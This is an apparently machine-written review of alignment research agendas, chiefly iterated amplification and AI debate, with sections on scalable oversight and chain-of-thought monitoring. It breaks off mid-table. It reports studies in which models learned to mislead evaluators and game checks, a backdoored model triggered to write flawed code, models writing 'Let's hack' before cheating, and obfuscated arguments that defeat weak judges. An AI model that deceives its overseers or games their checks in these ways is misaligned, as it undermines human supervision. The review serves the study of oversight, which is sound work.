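# Rise and fall of attention to four AI alignment agendas: amplification and debate, latent knowledge, activation steering, and chain-of-thought monitoring

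## Four alignment agendas and four possible causes of attention

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Between 2016 and 2026, researchers took up several approaches to alignment, and interest in some of them later faded. Four of these approaches are iterated amplification and debate, eliciting latent knowledge, activation steering, and chain-of-thought monitoring. The techniques have little in common, but they all address the difficulty of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check.

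### The supervision problem

The AI systems are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write, translate, answer questions and produce code. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of connected nodes, that learns patterns as training adjusts the connections. As the network processes an input, its nodes compute long lists of numbers called activations. These contain the information the model has derived from the input, but people cannot read them the way they read a sentence.

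After the first round of training, developers usually train a language model on human feedback. People rate a sample of its outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model until its outputs score well with the reward model. The weakness of this method is that a rating records what looked right to the rater, who may have been in a hurry.

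Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gap. They trained small language models in this way and paid evaluators to judge outputs from before and after the training. On one task, evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. On the other, students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. After the training, evaluators approved outputs more often, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Although nobody had set out to build a misleading model, the models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own checks. Evaluators with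 more time would presumably have done better, and the programming task rewarded models for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human ratings.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, a term from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Such systems did not exist in 2022, which made the problem hard to study. Bowman and colleagues therefore used a method Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. They chose tasks on which a model beats ordinary people but not experts, let ordinary people supervise it, and used experts or an answer key only to mark the outcome. In a first trial, people who could question an unreliable chat assistant beat the assistant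 alone by about 10 percentage points, and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The trial showed that experiments on oversight were possible, but it had ten participants and tested plain conversation, not more elaborate methods.

By 2026 the volume of AI output had also become part of the problem. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They argue that the amount of output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece becomes too hard for an expert to understand.

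### The agendas

An agenda is a line of research in which several papers, often from several organisations, share an aim or method. Its boundaries are fuzzy. According to the *Methodology* of a 2025 review of AI safety research, similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" can hold an agenda together.

Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a person helped by copies of the current model, then repeats the step with the improved model. Paul Christiano and colleagues published the main paper in 2018, and most of the work falls between 2016 and 2021. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues also proposed in 2018, trains two AI systems to argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Research on debate continued in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) still describes the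 evidence for debate as primarily theoretical. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading developer using such oversight protocols in production.

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even when a human would believe something else. The Alignment Research Center, a small organisation led by Christiano, published a report on it in December 2021 and ran a prize contest in early 2022. Other groups have since studied the problem experimentally.

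Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to its activations while it runs. It became popular in 2023, when "representation engineering" also appeared as a broader term for reading and changing high-level concepts inside a model. Researchers have continued to test and apply activation steering.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, an automated system reads that text and flags signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) brought the agenda to wide notice in July 2025, but related work on overseeing written reasoning goes back to 2022.

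### What could cause a wave

Attention means the people, papers, posts, money and laboratory use that an agenda receives. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, academics may stop writing about a technique in the same year that engineers start using it every day. A wave is a rise in attention, whether or not a fall follows. Attention has four possible causes, and each would produce a different order of events.

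| Cause | What it covers | What should come before a rise | What should come before a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | A measured outcome, proof or counterexample that bears on whether a method works | A measured gain | A failed test |
| Framing | The name, problem statement or thought experiment that presents an idea | A new name or problem statement, with no new measurement | A rival name or problem statement |
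| Prestige | The standing of authors, endorsers, laboratories or funders | An endorsement, a laboratory's adoption, or money | The sponsor's exit |
| Timing | Outside conditions, such as a new kind of model | A change in those conditions, while the idea itself is old | A further change that makes the idea less feasible or less urgent |

The results account's prediction about failed tests is harder to meet than its other half, because enthusiasm is easier to start than to stop. For example, Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. On a model that other researchers had deliberately built to write flawed code when it met a trigger, the probe separated bad outputs from good ones almost perfectly (99.3% on a scale where guessing gives 50%). On models that had learned to mislead without anyone intending it, the probe did no better than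 chance. If researchers follow results, a finding like this should lead them to work less on such probes, or at least to test them harder, and if they carry on as before, something else is holding their interest.

The latent knowledge contest is much stronger evidence against a measured gain as the cause of attention than it is for framing over prestige. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center stated that the problem was unsolved in the worst case: for every training strategy its staff had thought of, they could describe a model that answers a simple question wrongly despite knowing better. Contestants therefore had a problem statement and a set of counterexamples, but no measured success to build on. They still sent in 197 proposals, and the center's *ELK prize results* reports total awards of $274,000. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a blog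 post for general readers, described ELK as "a technical report / contest / paradigm". Framing could explain the interest, but so could the prize money and Christiano's existing reputation in the field.

Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) found in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* that prestige can help an idea spread independently of its quality. They mapped hiring among all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates in computer science, covering 5,032 academics. They first looked at five real topics and found 241 cases in which a department took one up. In 88 of these cases, the topic came with a new hire who already worked on it, and 81% of those 88 moved the topic from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. They then simulated ideas spreading through the hiring network like infections, with an idea's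 quality set as its chance of passing from one department to the next. Ideas of equal quality spread faster and further when they started at prestigious departments.

The simulation assumes that ideas move with hires, though, and the real data support this better for some topics than for others. For deep learning, the only one of the five topics that is close to alignment, hiring accounted for no more adoptions than chance would produce. Alignment researchers also learn of each other's work through preprints and internet forums, which a hiring network leaves out. The study shows that prestige can have an effect on its own, but not how much it matters in alignment.

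The effect of timing is clearest in chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers train reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, to write at length before they answer. Korbak and colleagues argue that this text is more revealing than the reasoning earlier models wrote when prompted, because the training mostly rewards the final answer, not the reasoning. On that account, the same monitoring proposal would have been less useful in 2022, when models' written reasoning revealed less.

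### Telling the causes apart

The causes also affect each other. A promising early result attracts a sponsor, who pays for a larger experiment, and a new kind of model may have made the early result possible. The paper by Korbak and colleagues is an extreme case. It appeared within a year of the first reasoning models, cited experiments in which models had written things like "Let's hack" before cheating, and gave researchers a shared term. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it. Any of the four causes would lead us to expect a surge of attention in the second half of 2025, so the surge alone doesn't support one over the others.

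Comparing cases is a better way to identify the causes of attention than studying a single case. One approach is to compare the same idea at two dates, which holds the idea fixed while conditions change. This is possible for the oversight of written reasoning, because a 2023 index of alignment research, co-compiled by a writer who signs as Gavin, lists an effort at Anthropic called "externalised reasoning oversight" with much the same aim as the later monitoring work. Another approach is to compare two similar results from sponsors of unequal standing, which holds the evidence fixed. Neither comparison isolates a single cause perfectly. By 2025, for example, the name and the endorsers of reasoning oversight had changed along with the models. Dates can also mislead. A paper takes months to write, so a burst of papers in autumn may be a response to something people heard in spring, and a laboratory's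 staff can know a result long before outsiders do.

An invented case illustrates the reasoning. In March 2018 two unknown students publish a way to catch false answers by asking a model the same question in ten wordings and distrusting it when the answers disagree. The method catches 60% of false answers on a standard test, where the best earlier method caught 45%. Three papers use it in the next two years. In May 2020 a famous laboratory publishes an essay that renames the method "echo testing" and reports no experiment, and forty papers follow by the end of 2021. In February 2022 a careful replication finds that the method catches only 44%. Papers continue at the same rate until January 2023, when the two researchers who wrote the essay move to other work, and then nearly stop.

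Results do not explain attention in this story, since the gain of 2018 attracted almost nobody and the failed test of 2022 put almost nobody off. Framing and prestige both fit, because the method got its name and the laboratory's backing on the same day. Suppose that a lecturer at a small college had already given the method a catchy name in 2019, and nobody followed. That favours prestige, and so does the collapse of 2023. But if a company first gave outsiders cheap access to a large model in April 2020, timing becomes a possible explanation again, because the lecturer may have been a year early. The next case to look for would be an equally obscure group that promoted the method in late 2020, after access became cheap. If it too found no followers, prestige would be the best explanation left.

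### Attention and merit

None of this settles whether the method in the example was any good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) counts the choice of research directions among "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled. The idea was widely accepted on poor evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give it up. Physicists could correct the mistake because experiments kept testing the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment lacks a safe equivalent, since the decisive test of a wrong safety judgement might be the release of a dangerous system.

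Neglect doesn't show that work is good or bad, either. The Alignment Research Center warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value. The 2025 reviewers say much the same about work missing from their list, which they say grew from earlier editions partly because they "looked harder". They also describe their new list of agendas as less "charisma-based" than the old one, which suggests that prestige had affected what reviewers counted as an agenda.

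A fall in attention is harder to interpret than a rise, because people announce new projects but seldom announce that they have dropped one. Gavin complained in 2023 that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed". Attention may fall because the method failed, because a larger project absorbed it, or because the people working on it left. According to the same index, recursive reward modelling, a relative of amplification in which models help people to evaluate other models, was supposedly not dead but had become one of the tools that OpenAI's Superalignment team would build. Most former staff of Ought, which the index lists under task decomposition, were by then working at a new organisation, Elicit, though the compilers could not establish the details. Several agendas in the index had the equivalent of one to four full-time researchers, so a single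 resignation could end the published work without anyone having tested the idea.

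## Iterated amplification, 2016 to 2021

Few alignment agendas have depended on one person as much as iterated amplification did on Paul Christiano. He developed the idea in blog posts from about 2016. He was a co-author on two of the main experiments and a board member of Ought, the nonprofit that ran the others.

Christiano proposed that a person who cannot judge a task alone should use the model as an assistant. If the two together do even slightly better than the model alone, their joint answers can serve as training data for a better model.

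### One question in two rounds

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a training loop in which a person, H, splits a question into subquestions, copies of a model, X, answer them, and H combines their answers into an answer to the original question. This combined system is written Amplify(H, X). The researchers then train X to give the system's final answer directly, without the steps in between, and the improved X answers the subquestions in the next round.

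A puzzle adapted from one of their test problems illustrates the loop. Eight people sit in numbered seats. Whenever a bell rings, everyone moves according to a card, which sends the person in seat 1 to seat 5, seat 5 to seat 2, seat 2 to seat 8, seat 8 to seat 3, and so on. Where does the person who starts in seat 1 sit after four bells? H may take only three steps per question, each either one look at the card or one question to a copy of X.

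In the first round X is untrained and answers at random, so H ignores it. H can still solve any puzzle with two or three bells by looking at the card. From seat 1, the first look gives seat 5 and the second gives seat 2. After training on many such answers, X can solve two-bell and three-bell puzzles immediately.

In the second round, H takes up the four-bell question, which H can't answer with three looks at the card. H asks one copy of X where a person who starts in seat 1 sits after two bells, and the copy answers seat 2. H asks another copy the same question about a person who starts in seat 2, and it answers seat 3. H therefore answers seat 3, and X trains on this and similar answers. X can now handle up to seven bells, because H can combine two three-bell answers with one look at the card. After three more rounds, X can handle up to 63.

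X was trained on the harder puzzles without being given the correct answers. H supplied only a way to split questions and combine answers, and Christiano and colleagues hoped the same method would work where no correct answers are available. Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system, where waiting to see how the system turned out would take ten years. Copies of X could estimate construction costs, look for risks and work out which groups of passengers each design serves badly. H would weigh these against each other, and X would learn H's value judgements along with the facts.

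### The tree and the assumption behind it

If every imitation were perfect, then after enough rounds the model would answer as H would with the help of many copies of H, each of whom could consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives a finite version, in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate parts of it to 100 very fast copies of yourself. If each copy can also delegate to 100 copies, you have 10,100 copies in total, and one more layer brings the total above a million.

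A real model can only approximate the tree. In *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (2020), Rafael Harth notes that HCH could play perfect chess by checking every line of play, which no model trained in this way could do. The case for safety also requires each round to preserve good intentions, so that a model trained to imitate an honest team is itself honest.

Factored cognition is Ought's term for breaking reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Amplification assumes that hard questions can be split this way until each piece is easy enough for a person to answer. The split need not be efficient. Christiano and colleagues note that if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. But some gain has to be available at every level of difficulty, and Harth warns that progress might stop at the first level where it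 isn't. Even if a good split exists, the person dividing the question might not be clever enough to find it.

### Testing whether questions split

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five artificial problems, including the seat puzzle with 64 seats and finding the shortest path through a network. A hand-written program took the role of H. The model learned all five tasks, but it needed somewhat more training steps than ordinary training on correct answers, and about twice the computation per question. It also needed far less supervision. The program demonstrated how to split questions only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct examples.

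The loop might well have failed, since a model that learns from its own earlier answers could also learn its own mistakes. But the researchers had picked problems that a program can split into smaller ones, and they say the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

Ought tried to find out using people and no machine learning. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. They used Mosaic, a web app in which participants split a question and answer one another's subquestions. They worked mostly on SAT reading-comprehension questions, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought (2018) reported that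 factored cognition "seems neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and expected its participants to manage such questions reliably with practice and more time.

A second experiment, Relay, gave each participant ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle before the next person took over with the notes. People made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. Each puzzle got only about 70 minutes on average, so some teams may have failed because they ran out of time. In the discussion of *Solving math problems by relay*, a forum post about the experiment, one participant recalled a puzzle about prime numbers that clearly needed a fast test for primes. Someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. However, programmers routinely split problems this way, and most of the questions that matter for alignment are not programming puzzles.

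In January 2020, Ought reported its most careful experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote claims about them that were almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They backed each claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Other participants then judged one step each, without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. A claim counted as true only if all its steps passed. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements.

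People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the procedure classified 69% of claims correctly, compared with 65% when participants saw quotations but no subclaims. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, and another reasonable rule gave 59%. Amplification depends on further splitting being helpful, and the difference between 69% and 65% was too small to show that it is.

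One mistake involved the false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was describing immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could tell, because it mentions, for example, that one of them is a college graduate. But the evidence was scattered, and the second expert couldn't fit it into a short quotation. Ought hoped that larger trees and written rebuttals would help with such cases but had not yet tried them.

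By 2021 language models could do much of the work. EleutherAI, a research collective, used decomposition to help GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, solve arithmetic tasks that it otherwise failed. At OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) attempted the much harder task of summarising whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They split each novel into passages and had GPT-3 summarise each passage, then summarise groups of summaries, until a single summary covered the book. Human raters compared each summary only with the text it directly summarised, so they didn't have to read the novel. Feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

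The team tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were not in its training data. Two people read each book, and each wrote a summary and scored the others from one to seven. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and more than 15% scored five, but on average they were much worse than the human summaries.

The failures resembled those at Ought. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with themes that build up through many small details, such as a growing resentment, because each detail is too minor to be included in a chapter summary. Errors accumulated up the tree of summaries. Training on the whole tree worked no better than training on its first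 branch.

This is the best evidence that splitting can work on a realistic task, but it covers only part of amplification. The team cut up the books by a fixed rule, so neither people nor models had to find a good split. The team also did not train a single model to go straight from a book to its summary. A summary that misses a theme is still useful, but a single missed fact may invalidate an argument that an AI system is safe.

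### Attention came before the experiments

Much of the discussion took place on the forum LessWrong, whose *Iterated Amplification* page lists 60 posts, the newest from July 2023. Counting them by year gives a rough picture of how attention rose and fell, but the count leaves out Christiano's own blog, where the idea first appeared.

| Year | Posts listed | Experiments reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (from March) | 21 | Toy problems (October); Mosaic and Relay (December) |
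| 2019 | 14 | |
| 2020 | 9 | Film reviews (January) |
| 2021 | 6 | Book summaries (September) |
| 2022 | 7 | |
| 2023 (to July) | 3 | |

Eleven of the 2018 posts appeared before the first paper with an experiment in it. Christiano then published 16 posts between November 2018 and early February 2019, most of them in a sequence that explained the approach. Some of the sequence was older material, such as the transcript of a talk that Ought had given in the spring. The post that linked to the experimental paper received one comment, while Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique of the approach received 54 and an FAQ received 74. A gap this wide suggests that people were more interested in arguments about the approach than in experimental results, even though a bare link usually gets fewer comments than an essay.

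Christiano's reputation probably helped as well. A researcher who helped develop recursive reward modelling, a related method, said on the forum that he wasn't sure how his own work fitted into Christiano's agenda, but still called him "a very brilliant researcher who is clearly doing great work on alignment". Others were confused too, and people kept writing explanations. Chi Nguyen published one in August 2020 that takes 39 minutes to read, and Harth wrote his guide that November for people who had found the existing ones confusing.

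The same researcher complained that the term seemed to cover debate, reward modelling and even the Go program AlphaGo, and that it was hard to see what it excluded. Christiano replied that debate did not belong on the list, and that he had introduced the concept mostly as "an analysis tool rather than a flag planting exercise". He had meant to narrow down the ways people might train aligned AI by naming a broad family of training methods, but he conceded that it was probably naive to expect others not to read the name as a claim to territory. Some of the attention to "amplification" may therefore have gone to related ideas that people called by the same name.

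### Christiano's change of view

In 2021 a newcomer who had found the sequence through a beginners' guide noticed that most of its articles dated from 2018 and asked whether anyone was still pursuing the idea. Christiano answered that he still considered amplification a plausible way to train very capable systems, but that its limits had led him to other methods.

His doubts were much older than that exchange. By his own account he was most optimistic around 2016, and until the middle of 2017 he thought something like amplification might work without big changes. By early 2018, months before the paper on toy problems and before the sequence that introduced many readers to the idea, he believed it needed fundamental extra ingredients. He later said his more recent posts largely made public what he already thought. If he remembers the dates correctly, public interest in amplification peaked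 after he had lost confidence in the original version.

One of Christiano's reasons concerned learning from large amounts of data, and his example was translation. Suppose nobody in the tree speaks the language being translated, but the tree has a huge collection of texts in it. Two branches could each study half the texts and report the patterns they found. Every later translation would depend on these findings, but Christiano thought they would be too large for the model to memorise and would take too much computation to work out again for each sentence. He also doubted that the method could rely on very large trees, partly because of the obfuscated arguments problem, which came out of research on debate.

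His proposed remedy was imitative generalisation, which Beth Barnes described on LessWrong in January 2021. The training process looks for a body of written knowledge, such as a grammar and dictionary of the unknown language, that seems plausible to a person and lets them predict the known examples well. The model then learns to answer new questions as that person would using this knowledge. Christiano saw this as an improvement on amplification that rests on very similar assumptions, and he soon found cases it didn't handle either. His work on the hardest of these led to the latent knowledge report.

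Christiano's reasons were counterexamples he had thought of, not failed experiments, and he admitted that nobody had written them up cleanly. They also reflected his standards, since he wanted a method with no conceivable case of failure. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on debate at OpenAI, was more willing to accept a method that was good enough in practice. A researcher with Irving's standards could have continued the work despite the same objections.

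Ought also changed direction. It lists no publications on factored cognition between January 2020 and September 2022, and during that time its main project became Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise academic papers. As early as 2018, Ought had said it needed to be clearer about how far it was a research lab and how far it was aiming at a product. Factored cognition survived as a way of building software. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer (2022) teaches programmers to write "recipes", programs that break a task into steps for a language model, so that people can supervise the steps as well as the result.

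### Wentworth's objection

In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that ordinary experience already counts against factored cognition. He accepts that some problems split well, citing assembly lines and competitive markets. But a method for aligning AI has to split nearly every problem, and a single one that people can't split may ruin it. In his view, companies and other institutions provide plenty of evidence that people are generally bad at dividing up hard thinking.

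He argues that HCH would inherit these faults because its parts are imitations of people. For example, a copy far down the tree might ignore its task and reply with a gripping argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The copies above pass on whatever convinces them, so a big enough tree selects for persuasive messages, whether or not they are true, even if every copy means well.

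Christiano and colleagues had used the same comparison in 2018 to reach the opposite conclusion. They wrote that organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of a model have an easier time because they have no office politics or conflicting interests. Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of the approach, made this point against Wentworth, arguing that economists trace much of the waste in organisations to people wanting different things, which copies of one person would not. Dai added that labour in the ideal tree is free, so a great deal of it could go to coordination.

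Wentworth answered that he had seen coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal. Another participant described his group house early in the pandemic, where housemates spent hours each week negotiating what they could safely do. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million risk of infection. The housemates trusted one another to be honest, but they still needed a price to learn how much their actions burdened one another. Dai said he was also sceptical of HCH and only thought that Wentworth was too confident.

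The shared-interests reply doesn't help with the film reviews or the novels, where the mistakes came from having seen too little. Neither the people who misjudged the activists nor the model that turned a dance into a proposal had any reason to mislead anyone.

Another commenter defended Ought's record, arguing that small groups without automation were never likely to solve hard textbook exercises and that Ought had always planned for larger trees in which software would reuse earlier work. The commenter also thought Ought had favoured experiments whose success would support a case for safety over ones whose failure would rule out factored cognition. If so, weak results gave nobody a clear reason to stop. The forum posts were already declining when the best result arrived in 2021.

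### Later uses, under this name and others

AutoGPT, a program in which a language model sets and carries out its own subtasks, became popular in 2023 and made task splitting fashionable. Someone then asked on LessWrong whether researchers should return to amplification. The question drew five comments, and attention to the agenda did not recover.

There is little evidence of direct use of iterated amplification since 2025. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on models that supply their own reward during training, cites both the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues and *LADDER* (2025), in which Toby Simonds and Akira Yoshiyama have a language model improve itself by recursively breaking problems down. These methods share the principle of learning hard tasks through easier ones, but they aim to make models more capable, whereas Christiano wanted to keep difficult work under human supervision.

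Christiano thought people would probably train models using the general form of the method even if they never read anything he wrote. He pointed out that around the same time, other researchers had published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by imitating its own improved play.

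## Debate between AI systems, 2018 to 2026

Christiano also helped invent debate, another 2018 proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their judges. Unlike amplification, debate later regained attention. He and a colleague found a serious flaw in it in 2020, and two experiments in 2022 found no benefit. Results improved from late 2023, and by August 2026 Google DeepMind had used debate to train a large language model.

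### The game and its central claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a contest between two AI systems. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. After training, users need only the opening answer and don't have to read a debate.

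Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now favours Bali. Bali's beaches and the Alaskan summer never came up, because each debater uses its turn on the point most likely to change the outcome. Amplification answers a whole tree of subquestions, whereas debate follows one path through it and relies on the opponent to choose the path where the argument is weakest. The debaters may also give the same answer, so the rules don't force either of them to defend a false one.

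The proposal depends on the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a system that lies will lose to one that exposes the lie, and both should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test. They worried in particular about belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and suggested that a majority vote among several judges might reduce it.

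### What a limited judge can decide

To study what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple program, H. It runs in polynomial time, so its work grows at a manageable rate with the length of the question q. On its own, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one system, Alice, proposes a solution x and H only has to check H(q, x), it can handle NP, which includes problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. Adding a second system, Bob, who can give any reply y, extends this to another level of problems, because Alice now wins only if her x makes H(q, x, y) true whatever y Bob chooses. When the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, H can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of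 time.

Counting prime numbers shows how little work the judge has to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must say how many are in each half of the range. She correctly puts four between 1 and 8, so she must claim three between 9 and 16, and Bob picks that half. She then claims one between 9 and 12 and two between 13 and 16, and Bob picks the second group. She claims one in 13 and 14 and another in 15 and 16, and Bob picks the last pair. She now has to say that 15 or 16 is prime, and the judge can easily check that neither is. For a range up to a billion, the debate needs only about 30 splits.

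But Bob has to know at every split which half contains the lie. In the theorem he always does, because it assumes perfect play, however much computing power that requires.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

The 2018 paper's only formal experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. Two players saw the whole image. The honest player had to name the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six random pixels and no debate, the judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels, it picked the honest player's digit over the other player's for 88.9% of images. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

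Part of this gain may come from the judge choosing between two digits in the debates but among ten on its own. The rules also helped the liar, which could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them worked. In a stricter version, the judge could pick any digit, and every wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. Accuracy was then 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still 15 and 11.5 points higher than with random pixels.

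The players were search programs that could consult the judge before each move, and the researchers decided in advance which one would be honest. The experiment therefore showed that an honest player could win this game, but it did not test whether a system would discover this through training.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language, but the dialogue models of 2018 were too weak. *Debate update*, a 2020 forum post by Barnes and Christiano, reported experiments in which people debated physics questions, playing the debaters as well as the judge. At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or by changing what their words meant halfway through. New rules dealt with most of these tricks, but Barnes and Christiano found no fix for obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong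 and neither debater knows which.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The honest debater says that the number has smaller factors and supports this with a quick test that can show factors exist without finding them. The dishonest debater says that there are none, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each contains no factors. With a million ranges, at most two of these claims are false. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but identifying it would mean factoring the number, which nobody has a practical way to do.

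The judge could check a range at random, but would have at most a two-in-a-million chance of finding an error. The dishonest debater can also claim that the proof behind the quick test has a mistake somewhere. Both sides then present a long argument whose steps look fine, and both say the other's argument must contain an error.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this case would cause trouble, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for factors. Their physics debates worried them more. A dishonest debater could support a false answer with a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that had about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater could then build on it with more claims of the same kind. With ten independent claims, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand, but the opponent may not be able to name a false one.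 As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might take too much computation. In 2020 it became clear that people can exploit this in ordinary language. This also weakened the theory, because Barnes and Christiano concluded that with debaters of limited power, the problems a judge can decide shrink from PSPACE to the class MA. These are roughly the problems for which someone can write down a complete proof that a fast judge can check with the help of random choices. Barnes and Christiano still thought debate could verify some arguments too long for an unaided person, but only if the argument was short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few. They recommended machine-learning experiments or theory over more debates between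 people.

### Two experiments that found no benefit

A group at New York University tested people anyway, asking the simpler question of whether reading arguments for both sides helps a judge at all. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, each with questions that had one right and one wrong answer. Hired writers argued for each answer in at most 500 characters and picked supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose an answer, with the full story in front of them. Quotations made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

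In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) followed up with a study that included counter-arguments, a five-minute limit and the best 16 of 32 judges. When judges had little reason to abstain, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the quotations alone and 72.2% after reading arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

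Neither format closely resembles the 2018 game. In the first study, the writers worked separately and did not reply to each other. In the second, each argument got one reply, from a writer who had not made the original case. Judges could not ask questions, and debaters could not press an opponent on a weak point. Judges could also spend their time reading the story, so the arguments had less to add. The first paper described its results as weak evidence against debate in general and suggested that several turns might be necessary.

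### Better results when the judge cannot see the evidence

Researchers got a different result on the same kind of reading question when they hid the story from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, the judge saw only what the debaters quoted from the story. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, possibly the wrong one. With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

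Debates between AI systems did no better than AI consultancies: judges chose the right answer 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. The AI debaters gave fewer than half as many quotations as human debaters, and 35% of the text they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. AI consultants were also bad at arguing for wrong answers, which made it harder for them to mislead judges.

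In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found a clear benefit from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They too hid the story from the judges, who were both people and weaker language models. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, though this could easily have made them less accurate.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) then extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models as judges. In most of these tasks, the judge could see the same information as the debaters, whose only advantage was greater capability. Debate no longer reliably beat having the judge answer the question alone.

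| Experiment | Judge | Access to the evidence | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Online workers | 90 seconds | Quotations alone | No better |
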